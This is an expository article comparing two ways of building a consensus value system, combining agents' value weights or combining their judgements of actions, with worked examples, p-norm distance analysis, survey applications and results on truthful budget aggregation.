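# Combining agents' value weights or combining their judgements of actions: two ways to build a consensus value system

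## What a value system contains and what a group can combine

In research on artificial intelligence and group decisions, a value system is a formal model of what somebody cares about and how those concerns apply to their possible actions. It has three parts: a list of values, such as safety or thrift; a judgement of every available action under every value; and a weight for each value, meaning its share of importance. Value system aggregation combines the value systems of a group's members into a single one that represents them all. The result is usually called a consensus value system, which is a little misleading because it is calculated and nobody need have agreed to it.

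A group can calculate its consensus weights in two ways. It can choose the weights closest to its members' own weights, or the weights that lead to judgements of actions closest to its members' own judgements. The two methods sometimes, but not always, produce the same weights.

### From weights to verdicts

An agent is any holder of a value system, usually a person, though it can also be a team or a country. For each action and each value, the agent gives a value judgement, a number from −1 to 1 that is positive if the action promotes the value and negative if it demotes it. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022), which presented the first method for combining value systems, illustrates this with dress at a funeral. Under the value of respect, a Western mourner would judge wearing black positively, while mourners in some Asian cultures would favour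 white.

The value weights are non-negative and sum to 1. (They have nothing to do with the weights inside a neural network.) Weights and value judgements together give the agent's overall score for an action, the action judgement:

$$u(a) = w \cdot g(a) = w_1 g_1(a) + w_2 g_2(a) + \dots + w_n g_n(a)$$

Here *w* is the list of weights and *g(a)* is the list of value judgements of action *a*. The dot multiplies each judgement by the weight of its value and adds up the results. Some papers call *u* the utility of the action.

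The numbers in the table below come from Abia Alonso (2025), a master's thesis at City St George's, University of London. He does not name the values or actions, so here the numbers represent a hypothetical resident's views on two transport projects.

| Value | Weight | Tram line: judgement | Tram line: weight × judgement | Wider road: judgement | Wider road: weight × judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
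| Environment | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.400 | −0.7 | −0.350 |
| Thrift | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.6 | −0.150 |
| Mobility | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.4 | 0.100 |
| **Action judgement** | | | **0.35** | | **−0.40** |

The resident favours the tram and opposes the road, mostly on environmental grounds. The road does better on mobility, but mobility carries only a quarter of the weight.

Much of the earlier work ranked values instead of weighting them, and a ranking can't produce these scores. If the resident's weights changed to 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the ranking would stay the same, with the environment first and the other two values tied, but the tram's score would rise from 0.35 to 0.71. Because the weighted formula adds products, a large enough gain under one value can always offset a loss under another, so the formula can't represent an agent who treats some value as a veto. Abia Alonso grants that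 people may not consciously reason in weights, and he calls the step from weights to a "moral utility function" an unexplored assumption.

In the original definitions, Lera-Leri and colleagues follow the philosopher Roderick Chisholm and give each action a second judgement under each value, for *not* doing it. In Abia Alonso's example, these second judgements add up to −0.025 for going without the tram and 0.20 for leaving the road alone. Surveys rarely include questions about inaction, so researchers make assumptions about these judgements. Lera-Leri and colleagues took the judgement of not acting to be the opposite of the judgement of acting, and Abia Alonso, in his own survey example, set it to zero. Neither assumption changes the resulting consensus (the first only counts every disagreement twice), so the judgement of doing the action is enough for most purposes.

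### Why a group would want a single value system

Participatory budgets are a common example. A city sets aside money, residents propose projects and vote on them, and the city funds those with enough support. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) cites a count of more than 10,000 such processes worldwide in 2021. It also reports that turnout is low. Paris, one of the more successful cases, drew 137,622 voters in 2023, about 6.5% of residents, and empirical studies have found that low turnout tilts the results towards wealthier citizens. A city that also had a value system for its whole population could consider it alongside the votes. Earlier work by Serramia and others tried this on real data, and the compromise between the two satisfied both voters and non-voters. A value system can also score a project that nobody has voted on, provided somebody supplies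 the value judgements for it.

Software that acts for many people at once also needs a consensus value system. A personal assistant can use its owner's value system alone to decide how much of the owner's data to collect, but a system that helps a government choose between water policies has no single person's value system to use.

A group could apply existing rules for combining rankings to its values, treating each value as a candidate in an election. But the group wants the ranking in order to choose actions. Abia, Serramia and Alonso argued in *Finding our common moral values* (2025), a longer draft of the same workshop paper, that a good method therefore has to consider how the combined preferences will affect those choices.

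A group could also reach a shared value system through discussion, for example in a citizens' panel, instead of computing one. People do change their minds in such discussions, whereas aggregation treats everyone's value system as fixed. But deliberation is slower than aggregation, can produce different results from the same starting value systems, and is open to groupthink.

### What has to happen first

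*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides value inference into three steps: identification, estimation and aggregation. Identification determines which values matter in a given context. In traffic planning, for example, safety matters and tradition probably doesn't. Estimation works out how much each value matters to each person, and aggregation combines these individual results.

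Values are hard to estimate because people who are asked about them directly tend to give hypothetical answers that don't match what they do. Researchers therefore prefer to work from choices and the reasons people give for them. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each participant divided 100 points among six policy options and explained the choice. The estimation method, by Siebert and others, first records which values are relevant to which options for that person, then scores each value by adding up the points of the options it is relevant to. In the worked example, a participant gives the six options 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all four options that received points, so it scores 100. Self-determination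 is relevant to only the first two, so it scores 70. The 2024 article then keeps only the order of the values, which discards the size of the differences between their scores.

More recent work by Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tries to learn from behaviour both what each value means in a setting and how much weight an agent gives it. It again models the value system as a weighted sum. They test the method on a simulated firefighting task and on route choice in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the route-choice task the values are correlated, which makes the agent's value system harder to learn. This also matters for aggregation, because if the same routes do well under two different values, an observer can know an agent's verdicts on routes quite accurately and still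 be unsure how the agent splits the weight between the two values.

Liscio and colleagues also warn that, at the final step, people may cluster around several positions, in which case a single consensus "might not be representative of any individual". *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method in which agents sort themselves into groups, each with its own shared value system. Applied to 876 participants from the Dutch consultation, the method produced one group under the loosest limits on how far each participant would move and 45 under the tightest. Many of the 45 groups consisted of one person.

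### Caring alike or deciding alike

A group that wants one value system can build a consensus that resembles its members in what they care about or in what they would decide.

The resident in the table has a neighbour who accepts every value judgement there but gives the values different weights: 0.1 for the environment, 0 for thrift and 0.9 for mobility. Her score for the tram is 0.08 + 0.27 = 0.35, the same as the resident's, even though their weights are far apart. Her score for the road is −0.07 + 0.36 = 0.29, while his is −0.40. How much they disagree therefore depends on whether we compare their weights or their judgements of actions and, if we compare judgements, on which actions are being decided.

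Value-weight aggregation chooses the consensus weights closest to the agents' weights, without taking actions into account. Judgement-based aggregation also produces a set of weights, but it chooses the ones whose judgements of actions are closest to the agents' judgements. Abia Alonso calls the two methods value-oriented and action-oriented aggregation.

### What "closest" means

Both methods need a measure of distance, and both use the same family of measures. Take some numbers *x₁, x₂, …* and a candidate *c* to stand for them all. The distance is

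$$D_p(c) = \left( \sum_k |x_k - c|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

and the best candidate is the one that makes it smallest. The exponent *p* can be any number from 1 upwards, and the higher it is, the more the large gaps dominate the sum. In the limit, when *p* is infinite, only the largest gap counts.

Abia Alonso illustrates this with the numbers 5, 9 and 10. With *p* = 1 the best candidate is the median, 9. With *p* = 2 it is the mean, 8. With *p* = ∞ it is the mid-range, 7.5, halfway between the lowest number and the highest. Each candidate wins on its own criterion and loses on the other two:

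| Candidate | Sum of gaps (*p* = 1) | Sum of squared gaps (*p* = 2) | Largest gap (*p* = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | **5** | 17 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | **14** | 3 |
| 7.5 | 6.5 | 14.75 | **2.5** |

The value of *p* determines how much an outlier can move the result. If the 5 became a 0, the median would stay at 9, but the mean would fall to about 6.3 and the mid-range to 5. A high *p* therefore protects people with unusual views, but it also rewards anyone who exaggerates. Liscio and colleagues note that when *p* is infinite, a single false report can significantly change the outcome.

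The same pattern appears in real data. In 2022, Lera-Leri and colleagues used the European Values Study, a large opinion survey, to give each of 34 countries a degree of preference for religiosity over permissiveness, on a scale where 0.5 means indifference. With every country counting equally, the consensus was 0.504 at *p* = 1 and 0.580 at *p* = ∞. The *p* = ∞ consensus is the midpoint between the two most extreme countries, Georgia at 0.94 and the Czech Republic at 0.22, so the positions of the other 32 don't affect it. Weighting countries by population lowered the *p* = 1 consensus to 0.444, which favours permissiveness, and left the *p* = ∞ consensus unchanged.

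The ethical labels for these settings vary across the literature. Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian and *p* = ∞ egalitarian, while Abia Alonso's thesis uses "egalitarian" for *p* = 2 and "fairness" for *p* = ∞. The value of *p* is therefore a safer guide than the label. "Utilitarian" here means the smallest total disagreement with the consensus, and the formula does not measure welfare.

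### How the distinction arose

The 2022 method of Lera-Leri and colleagues combines agents' value judgements and their preferences over values in two separate steps. Each step finds the consensus closest to the agents' own judgements or preferences. The researchers recommend being able to set a different *p* for each step. Their 2024 journal article keeps the two-step design and applies it to the Dutch consultation as well as the European survey. Neither version includes a step that checks what the combined value system implies for an action overall.

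Abia Alonso objected to this in his thesis, dated March 2025. He argued that preferences and judgements belong together, because a high weight on "security" means little once averaging across the group has removed what security implies. In his own framework, all agents share the same value judgements and differ only in their weights. He defined both methods within it, compared them, and gave the judgement-based one a guiding rule he named the value utility alignment principle, under which the consensus should score actions as closely as possible to the way the agents do.

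The August 2025 workshop paper with Serramia and Alonso restates the rule as minimal decision divergence. This name may predate the one in the thesis, since Abia Alonso lists a talk from December 2024 whose description already includes it. The restatement also changes the meaning slightly, because the thesis measures differences between scores, while the workshop paper is about decisions, such as which projects in a participatory budget get the money. Since a small difference in scores can reverse a decision and a large one can leave it unchanged, a method that does well on scores may do badly on decisions.

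Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues limit how far an agreement may differ from each member, citing minimal decision divergence as the reason. But they apply these limits to the weights and to the value judgements separately. Keeping both close keeps the action judgements close, but it also rules out agreements like the one between the resident and his neighbour, who reach the same verdict on the tram from very different weights.

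Little evidence compares the two methods directly. The workshop paper contains guidelines but no experiments, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues compare their groups only with the older two-step method. The direct comparison, which consists of proofs, random trials and one application to survey data, comes mainly from a single master's thesis.

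## Combining the weights

Value-weight aggregation works from a table with one row for each agent and one column for each value. If $w_{ki}$ is the weight agent *k* gives value *i*, and $w_i$ is the weight of that value in the consensus, the method chooses the consensus weights that minimise

$$\sum_k \sum_i |w_{ki} - w_i|^p$$

The consensus weights, like the agents' own, can't be negative and must sum to 1. The formula here is the earlier distance formula without its final root. Leaving out the root doesn't change which weights are best. When *p* is infinite, only the largest single gap counts.

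The formula measures only closeness in priorities and includes no actions, so a city would reach the same consensus if it considered a library and a swimming pool instead of the tram and the road. This is useful when nobody knows which decisions will come up. Abia Alonso gives the example of a charity combining its donors' priorities. But without actions, the formula treats every pair of values as equally different. Moving 0.1 of somebody's weight from the environment to thrift counts as much as moving it to mobility, even if the environment and thrift favour all the same projects.

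### One group, three answers

Suppose a shopkeeper who cares mostly about thrift joins the resident and the neighbour from the transport example. The lower half of the table gives the median, mean and mid-range of each column.

| | Environment | Thrift | Mobility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Neighbour | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Shopkeeper | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
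| **Median** | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.80** |
| **Mean** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | **1.00** |
| **Mid-range** | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.475 | **1.10** |

With *p* = 2 the consensus is the row of means. Each agent's weights sum to 1, so their averages do too, and no other set of weights does as well. (Judgement-based aggregation also gives the mean at *p* = 2.)

With *p* = 1, the medians would minimise the total distance, but they sum to only 0.80, so another 0.20 must be added. Raising a weight above its median moves it towards one agent and away from the other two, so each 0.01 added increases the total distance by 0.01, whichever value receives it. Adding all 0.20 to the environment gives weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25; adding it to thrift gives 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25; and adding it to mobility gives 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. The total distance is 2.1 in each case and for any mixture of the three. The three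 sets differ on which value matters most to the group, and the first is the resident's own set of weights.

With *p* = ∞ the mid-ranges sum to 1.10, so at least one weight must be lower than its mid-range. The widest disagreement is over mobility, where the neighbour's 0.90 and the shopkeeper's 0.05 are 0.85 apart. The consensus weight for mobility must therefore be 0.475, which is 0.425 from each, because any other weight would be further from one of them. The formula doesn't determine how the environment and thrift share the remaining 0.525, since thrift can have any weight from 0.225 to 0.425 without creating a gap above 0.425.

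Abia Alonso argues that the solution is unique whenever *p* is above 1. This is true when *p* is finite, but not when *p* is infinite, because then only the largest gap counts and the smaller ones can vary freely. A very large finite *p* would give the three people weights of about 0.20, 0.325 and 0.475.

These corrections are unnecessary when there are only two values, because each agent's second weight is 1 minus the first. The two medians therefore always sum to 1, and so do the two mid-ranges.

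### When every answer is equally good

In the thesis's example, three agents each put all their weight on a different value. Abia Alonso reports equal weights of one third as the consensus for every *p*. This is the only solution at *p* = 2 and *p* = ∞, but one of infinitely many at *p* = 1.

Take the agent who cares only about the first value. The gap on that value is 1 − *w₁*, and the gaps on the other two add up to *w₂* + *w₃*, which is also 1 − *w₁*. The agent's total distance from the consensus is therefore 2(1 − *w₁*). Adding up all three agents gives

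$$2(1-w_1) + 2(1-w_2) + 2(1-w_3) = 6 - 2 = 4$$

whatever the weights are. Giving everything to one agent's favourite value costs 4, and so does splitting the weight equally. The thesis allows that several optimal solutions could exist at *p* = 1 but expects them to be "nearby", and here they include every possible set of weights. Scaling the medians up until they sum to 1 doesn't help either, because all three medians are zero.

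Ties are also unavoidable at *p* = 1 when two agents disagree. Any consensus that lies between them on every value, including either agent's own weights, has the same total distance from them.

In practice, the answer a computer returns at *p* = 1 may depend on where its search began. Abia Alonso's program improves candidate weights step by step and does not favour one optimum over another. A group using *p* = 1 therefore needs a rule for breaking ties. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula to divide a budget among projects, and chooses the most even of the tied divisions, the one with the highest entropy. This rule produces equal weights for the three single-minded agents, but also for the resident, the neighbour and the shopkeeper, none of whom considers the three values equally important.

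### Rankings and pairwise preferences

Lera-Leri and colleagues apply the same kind of distance to other descriptions of people's priorities. They combine the positions of the values in each person's ranking for the Dutch consultation, and each country's degrees of preference between pairs of values for the European survey.

Their method also gives each person or country *i* a degree of influence, written here as *sᵢ*, and multiplies that person's terms in the sum by it. If *Tᵢ* is the list of numbers describing *i*, and *x* is the consensus list, then minimising the distance is the same as solving

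$$\min_x \|Ax - b\|_p, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} s_1^{1/p} I \\ \vdots \\ s_N^{1/p} I \end{bmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{bmatrix} s_1^{1/p}\, T_1 \\ \vdots \\ s_N^{1/p}\, T_N \end{bmatrix}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. Each block of *Ax* − *b* is the difference between the consensus and one member, scaled by that member's influence. Statisticians call this an ℓp-regression, and the familiar method of least squares is the case where *p* = 2.

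Writing the problem this way makes the proof for *p* = 2 short. The least-squares solution is $x = (A^\top A)^{-1} A^\top b$. Since *A* is a stack of scaled identity matrices, $A^\top A$ is just the total influence times the identity, and $A^\top b$ is the sum of everyone's numbers multiplied by their influence. Dividing one by the other gives

$$x = \frac{\sum_i s_i T_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

which is the weighted mean.

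It also makes other values of *p* practical to compute. Earlier work with this distance could handle only *p* = 1 and *p* = ∞, which linear programming can solve. For other values, Lera-Leri and colleagues use iteratively reweighted least squares, an algorithm that solves a series of least-squares problems and adjusts the importance of each gap after each one, according to the gap's size. They chose a version that is guaranteed to reach the solution for any *p*.

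Rankings and pairwise preferences don't have to sum to 1, so the method can find each number in the consensus separately and the medians need no correction. But the consensus may not be a ranking anyone could hold, with cost-effectiveness in position 2.14, for example.

### What changing p did in two surveys

Lera-Leri and colleagues used 795 individual rankings of five values from the Dutch energy consultation. All participants had equal influence. The table gives the consensus position of each value, with lower numbers meaning higher priority.

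| *p* | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The researchers treat positions within 0.05 of each other as tied. At *p* = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first place. From *p* = 2 to *p* = 10, cost-effectiveness is first, nature is second, and the other three values tie for third. At *p* = ∞, all five values tie. This is likely in any large and varied group, because somebody will rank almost any value first and somebody else will rank it last, which puts its consensus position at third, halfway between first and fifth.

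Moving from *p* = 1 to *p* = ∞ reduced the largest gap between a participant's position for a value and the consensus position from 3 places to 2, and raised the average gap by only about 8%. However, the resulting egalitarian consensus is useless for setting priorities, which these figures don't measure.

Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest two landmarks to help a decision-maker choose *p*. At the transition point, which was about 3 for the Dutch rankings, the consensus is equally far from the *p* = 1 and *p* = ∞ results. Beyond the limit point, which was 13 for the same rankings, they treat the consensus as practically the same as at infinity. But they place the limit point where another step up in *p* barely changes the distance, and small changes can still add up. At *p* = 10, cost-effectiveness is clearly ahead of every other value and 0.26 of a place from its position at infinity, where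 it is ahead of none.

In the European Values Study, the choice of *p* reversed the result when countries were weighted by population. The preference for religiosity over permissiveness was 0.444 at *p* = 1, 0.495 at *p* = 2 and 0.521 at *p* = 3, so the consensus switched from permissiveness to religiosity between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3. When countries had equal influence, the consensus favoured religiosity throughout, at 0.535 for *p* = 2 and 0.548 for *p* = 3. The transition point (between 2 and 3) and the limit point (6) were lower than in the Dutch case.

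The switch happens because a higher *p* gives more importance to outliers such as Georgia and also weakens the population weights. Each gap is scaled by $s_i^{1/p}$, which approaches 1 as *p* grows. In a group of two countries, one with a hundred times the population of the other, the consensus at *p* = 1 is the larger country's own position. At *p* = 2 it is a hundred times closer to the larger country than to the smaller one, at *p* = 3 ten times closer, and at infinity halfway between them. Raising *p* to protect minorities therefore also changes how much each country's population counts.

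In the European figures, the preference for religiosity is the share of a country's respondents who called religion important in their lives, and the researchers counted the rest as preferring permissiveness. The reversal shows how much *p* can matter, but it isn't good evidence about what Europeans value.

### Mixing values of p

If no single *p* is clearly right, a group could use several at once. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making* (Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2024) minimises a weighted sum of the distances for different values of *p*. The weights can reflect how many people in the group support each principle.

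Adding the distances directly doesn't work, because they are on different scales. The researchers tested the method on a forest plan in Lycksele, Sweden, for which seven recreational users had compared five criteria in pairs. The distance was 184.17 for *p* = 1 and 4 for *p* = ∞, and giving the two equal importance produced exactly the *p* = 1 consensus. They therefore divide each distance by the smallest value it can reach on its own. The table shows the gaps between the individual comparisons and the consensus.

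| *p* | Largest gap | Average gap | Variance of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 1.05 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 4.57 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| ∞ | 4.00 | 3.03 | 1.75 |
| 1 and ∞, added directly | 6.00 | 1.05 | 2.47 |
| 1 and ∞, rescaled | 4.00 | 1.13 | 1.92 |
| 1, 2 and ∞, rescaled | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.70 |

The rescaled mixture of 1 and ∞ has the same largest gap as *p* = ∞ alone, so it is also an optimal solution for *p* = ∞. Its average gap, however, is little more than a third as big. More than one solution was therefore optimal for *p* = ∞, and the solver had returned one with a much larger average gap than necessary. For groups that want to limit the worst disagreement, adding a little of another *p* is a sensible way to break such ties.

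Salas-Molina and colleagues also raise each person's influence to the power *p*, as $s_i^p$, so that it doesn't fade as *p* grows. They found little difference between *p* = 3 and *p* = ∞ in the forest data and concluded that values of *p* other than 1, 2 and ∞ are hard to interpret. They limit the finding to their own dataset. The Dutch rankings still change a good deal after *p* = 3, which supports that caution.

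### Letting the group choose p

Someone still has to choose *p*. Trevorrow and Ajmeri (2025) leave this to the agents in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*. Each agent states how strongly it prefers an egalitarian principle to a utilitarian one. The method combines these preferences at *p* = 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on, stopping when another step barely changes the result. It then averages the results, finds the *p* whose result is closest to that average, and uses that *p* to combine the agents' preferences over values.

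Oddly, the *p* that the published procedure produces depends on how the agents' answers are spread, but not on which principle they favour. If every egalitarian in a group became an equally strong utilitarian, and every utilitarian an equally strong egalitarian, every combined preference would flip and so would their average, but *p* would stay the same.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri tested the method on 23 countries in the 2016 European Social Survey, using two values, tradition and hedonism, and one action, an EU-wide social benefit scheme. They derived each country's principle from its respondents' views on whether a fair society should have small differences in living standards. The method gave *p* = 2.5. They compared the result with four alternatives: *p* = 1, *p* = 10 as a stand-in for infinity, the transition point of Lera-Leri and colleagues (2.2 here), and the mixture of Salas-Molina and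 colleagues. They then counted each country as voting for the consensus closest to its own value system.

| Method | First choices | Borda points | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* chosen by the agents (2.5) | 10 | 76 | 0.114 |
| Transition point (2.2) | 7 | 70 | 0.062 |
| *p* = 1 | 4 | 27 | 0.318 |
| Mixture of several *p* | 1 | 39 | 0.076 |
| *p* = 10 | 1 | 18 | 0.651 |

Letting the agents choose won both votes, although the transition point and the mixture had smaller median distances. (Borda points are given for second and third places as well as first.) But the five methods barely differed on the values themselves, with the preference for tradition over hedonism ranging from 0.35 to 0.37. Trevorrow and Ajmeri also repeated the test with eight sets of invented principle preferences, and the transition point won both votes in all but the one where the agents' principles were closely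 aligned with their values. These results only weakly support asking people about principles, since a *p* calculated from the value systems alone usually did better.

The test also assumes that everyone answers honestly. Trevorrow and Ajmeri acknowledge that agents who know they are in a minority could claim to be more egalitarian than they are, to give their own values more influence.

### Who gains by exaggerating

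The same problem affects the value weights. In the transport example, the resident's weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and the group's mean weights are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. The gaps between his weights and the mean add up to 0.40. If he claims to care only about the environment, the mean becomes about 0.47, 0.22 and 0.32, and the gaps from his true weights add up to 0.13.

Medians are less sensitive to extreme reports. With *p* = 1 and the most-even rule for ties, the consensus in the example weights each value at one third, and these weights stay the same when the resident exaggerates.

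This holds generally, as research on participatory budgeting has proved. A proposal for dividing a budget among projects is a list of non-negative shares that sum to 1, just like a list of value weights. Freeman and colleagues assume that voters want the final division to be as close as possible to their own proposal, measured by adding up the gaps in each project's share. Goel and others had already shown that voters with these preferences have no reason to lie if the final division minimises the total of these distances, which is value-weight aggregation at *p* = 1. Freeman and colleagues also prove this for their own tie-breaking rule. The proofs don't cover a program that returns whichever tied answer it finds first.

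The drawback of *p* = 1 is that a small majority can determine the whole consensus. If 100 people put all their weight on one value and 99 put all of theirs on another, the *p* = 1 consensus gives the first value a weight of 1, while the mean would split the weight almost equally. Freeman and colleagues call a rule proportional if, whenever each person puts all their weight on one option, each option's share of the weight matches its share of supporters. The mean is proportional but rewards people for exaggerating their weights. The *p* = 1 consensus removes that incentive but is not proportional.

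Some rules achieve both. For two options, Hervé Moulin showed that every rule under which voters can't gain by lying, and which treats them alike and responds continuously to their reports, adds *n* + 1 fixed imaginary votes, called phantoms, to the *n* real ones and takes the median. With three or more options, the medians usually don't sum to 1, so Freeman and colleagues start all the phantoms at 0 and move them up until the medians do. They prove that no voter can gain by lying under any rule of this kind. Moving the phantoms one at a time gives the *p* = 1 consensus with the most-even tie-break, while keeping them evenly spaced gives a proportional rule that they call independent markets.

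The independent markets rule is proportional but sometimes wasteful, meaning that it chooses a division when another would be closer to some voters' wishes and no further from anyone's. Among the sliding-phantom rules, only the *p* = 1 version always avoids this. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) left open whether there are honest rules outside this family that treat all voters alike and all projects alike and respond continuously to reports. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024), De Berg, Freeman and colleagues found some, but proved that these rules can't improve on the known limits to fairness. Brandt and others (2025) showed that no honest rule can be proportional and also avoid wasteful results.

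In *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026) calculate how much total satisfaction a group can lose by using a proportional rule instead of *p* = 1. They measure a voter's satisfaction by the overlap between the voter's proposal and the outcome, then divide the total overlap under *p* = 1 by the total under the proportional rule. With *m* options, the best proportional rules keep this ratio to at most (√*m* + 1)/2, which is about 1.37 for three options and 1.62 for five. Under one of those rules, UtilProp, voters also can't gain by misreporting their proposals. No previously known rule with both properties gives a higher total overlap in any case. A group that wants honest reports and some protection for minorities could use UtilProp to combine value weights, though the papers on value systems have so far considered only the choice of *p*.

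All these guarantees assume that people want the consensus weights to be close to their own. Suppose that all three people accept the value judgements in the transport example, but the resident only wants the tram to get the score it has under his true weights, 0.35. If everyone reports honestly and *p* = 1, the consensus weights are equal and the tram scores 0.20. If he instead copies the neighbour's weights of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, two of the three reports are identical and those weights become the consensus. They are much further from his own, but the tram now scores exactly 0.35. He therefore has a good reason to lie about his priorities if he wants a particular verdict on the tram, though he would have none if he only wanted the consensus weights to be close to his own.

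## Combining the judgements that the weights produce

Judgement-based aggregation compares the scores that people's weights give to a list of actions. If $u_k(a)$ is agent *k*'s judgement of action *a*, the method chooses the consensus weights *w* that minimise

$$\sum_k \sum_a |u_k(a) - u(a)|^p, \qquad u(a) = w \cdot g(a)$$

The constraints on the weights and the treatment of infinite *p* are the same as before. All agents share the value judgements *g(a)*, so they disagree about an action only if their weights differ.

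The table applies the formula to the three people in the transport example.

| | Tram line | Wider road |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | 0.35 | −0.40 |
| Neighbour | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Shopkeeper | −0.07 | −0.58 |
| **Consensus, *p* = 1** | 0.35 | −0.40 |
| **Consensus, *p* = 2** | 0.21 | −0.23 |

With *p* = 1, the best score for each project is the median. The two medians happen to be the resident's own scores, so his weights become the consensus. With *p* = 2, the best scores are the means, which come from the mean weights of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40.

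Abia Alonso recommends the method when a group knows its possible actions in advance and cares mainly about their consequences, as in participatory budgeting or disaster response. Because the calculation grows with the number of actions, Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest using a sample when the list is long, though the answer is then only approximate.

### One set of weights behind every score

A group could get closer to its members' scores by choosing the best score for each action separately, but the results might not fit any set of value weights. Suppose three agents each care about a different value and are scoring three projects. Each project scores 1 on a different value and 0 on the other two, so it gets a 1 from one agent and a 0 from the other two. At *p* = 1, the best score for each project is the median, which is 0. No weights can produce three zeros, because the projects' scores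 here equal the weights, which must sum to 1. The total distance from the agents' scores is 3 for the zeros and 4 for any set of weights.

In return for that extra distance, the group can give reasons for its scores. Under the mean weights, the tram's 0.21 is the sum of 0.24 for the environment, −0.15 for thrift and 0.12 for mobility. The city can therefore explain that the tram is expensive but its benefits to the environment and mobility outweigh the cost. Abia and colleagues consider the approach particularly suitable for systems that must justify their recommendations.

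### Doing an action and leaving it undone

In the thesis, the formula has a second term for every action, which compares the agents' scores for *not* doing it with the consensus score. The scores for doing and not doing an action needn't be opposites. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) require only that doing and not doing an action aren't both praiseworthy or both blameworthy under the same value.

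Abia Alonso and colleagues give the example of a traffic accident, where the judgement under benevolence is 1 for helping and −1 for not helping. Running into a burning building to save a stranger might instead get 1, and not doing so 0, because it is admirable but few people would call it a duty.

The calculation treats not doing an action as another action with its own value judgements, which can provide extra information about the weights. In Abia Alonso's numbers, for example, the judgements of not building the tram under the three values are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. Someone who knew a resident's scores for building it and for not building it could work out all three of that resident's weights, which is impossible from the first score alone. Researchers usually assume that the judgements of not doing an action are zero or the exact opposites of those for doing it, and such judgements add no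 information about the weights.

### Three agents and one action

Abia Alonso illustrates the method with an example about commuting by private car. Three agents each put all their weight on a different value: individual freedom, environmentalism or transport efficiency. The judgement of car commuting is 1 for individual freedom. It is −1 for environmentalism, and also for transport efficiency because the roads can't accommodate all the commuters. He sets the judgements of not commuting by car to zero, since people who don't drive could travel in many other ways.

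The agents' scores for car commuting are therefore 1, −1 and −1. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the consensus weights of freedom, environmentalism and efficiency, the consensus score is

$$u = w_1 - w_2 - w_3 = w_1 - (1 - w_1) = 2w_1 - 1$$

so the weight of freedom is $w_1 = (1+u)/2$. The best score depends on *p*:

- With *p* = 1, the total distance is (1 − *u*) + 2(1 + *u*) = 3 + *u*. This is smallest when *u* is as low as possible, at −1, which is the median.
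- With *p* = 2, the total is (1 − *u*)² + 2(1 + *u*)² = 3 + 2*u* + 3*u*². Its slope, 2 + 6*u*, is zero at *u* = −1/3, the mean.
- With *p* = ∞, the largest gap is the larger of 1 − *u* and 1 + *u*. The two are equal at *u* = 0, the mid-range, and moving in either direction makes one of them bigger.

For any finite *p* above 1, setting the slope to zero gives $w_1 = 1/(1 + 2^{1/(p-1)})$.

| *p* | Consensus score | Weight of freedom | Other two weights together |
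|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −0.17 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The three agents' value weights are equally far apart, so when the weights are aggregated directly, one third for each value is optimal for every *p*. When judgements are aggregated instead, the split is two against one, because the environmentalist and the efficiency advocate oppose car commuting to the same degree, though for different reasons. At *p* = 1 the majority prevails and freedom gets no weight in the consensus. At *p* = ∞ the size of the majority doesn't matter, and freedom gets half the weight, enough to offset the other two values.

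### Weights that the scores leave open

Abia Alonso reports complete sets of weights for this example: 0, 0.50 and 0.50 for *p* = 1, one third each for *p* = 2, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for *p* = ∞. But the score determines only the weight of freedom. Environmentalism and transport efficiency yield the same judgement of car commuting, so the group can divide the remaining weight between them in any proportion without changing the score. At *p* = 2, for example, weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 0 give the same score as weights of 1/3, 0 and 2/3.

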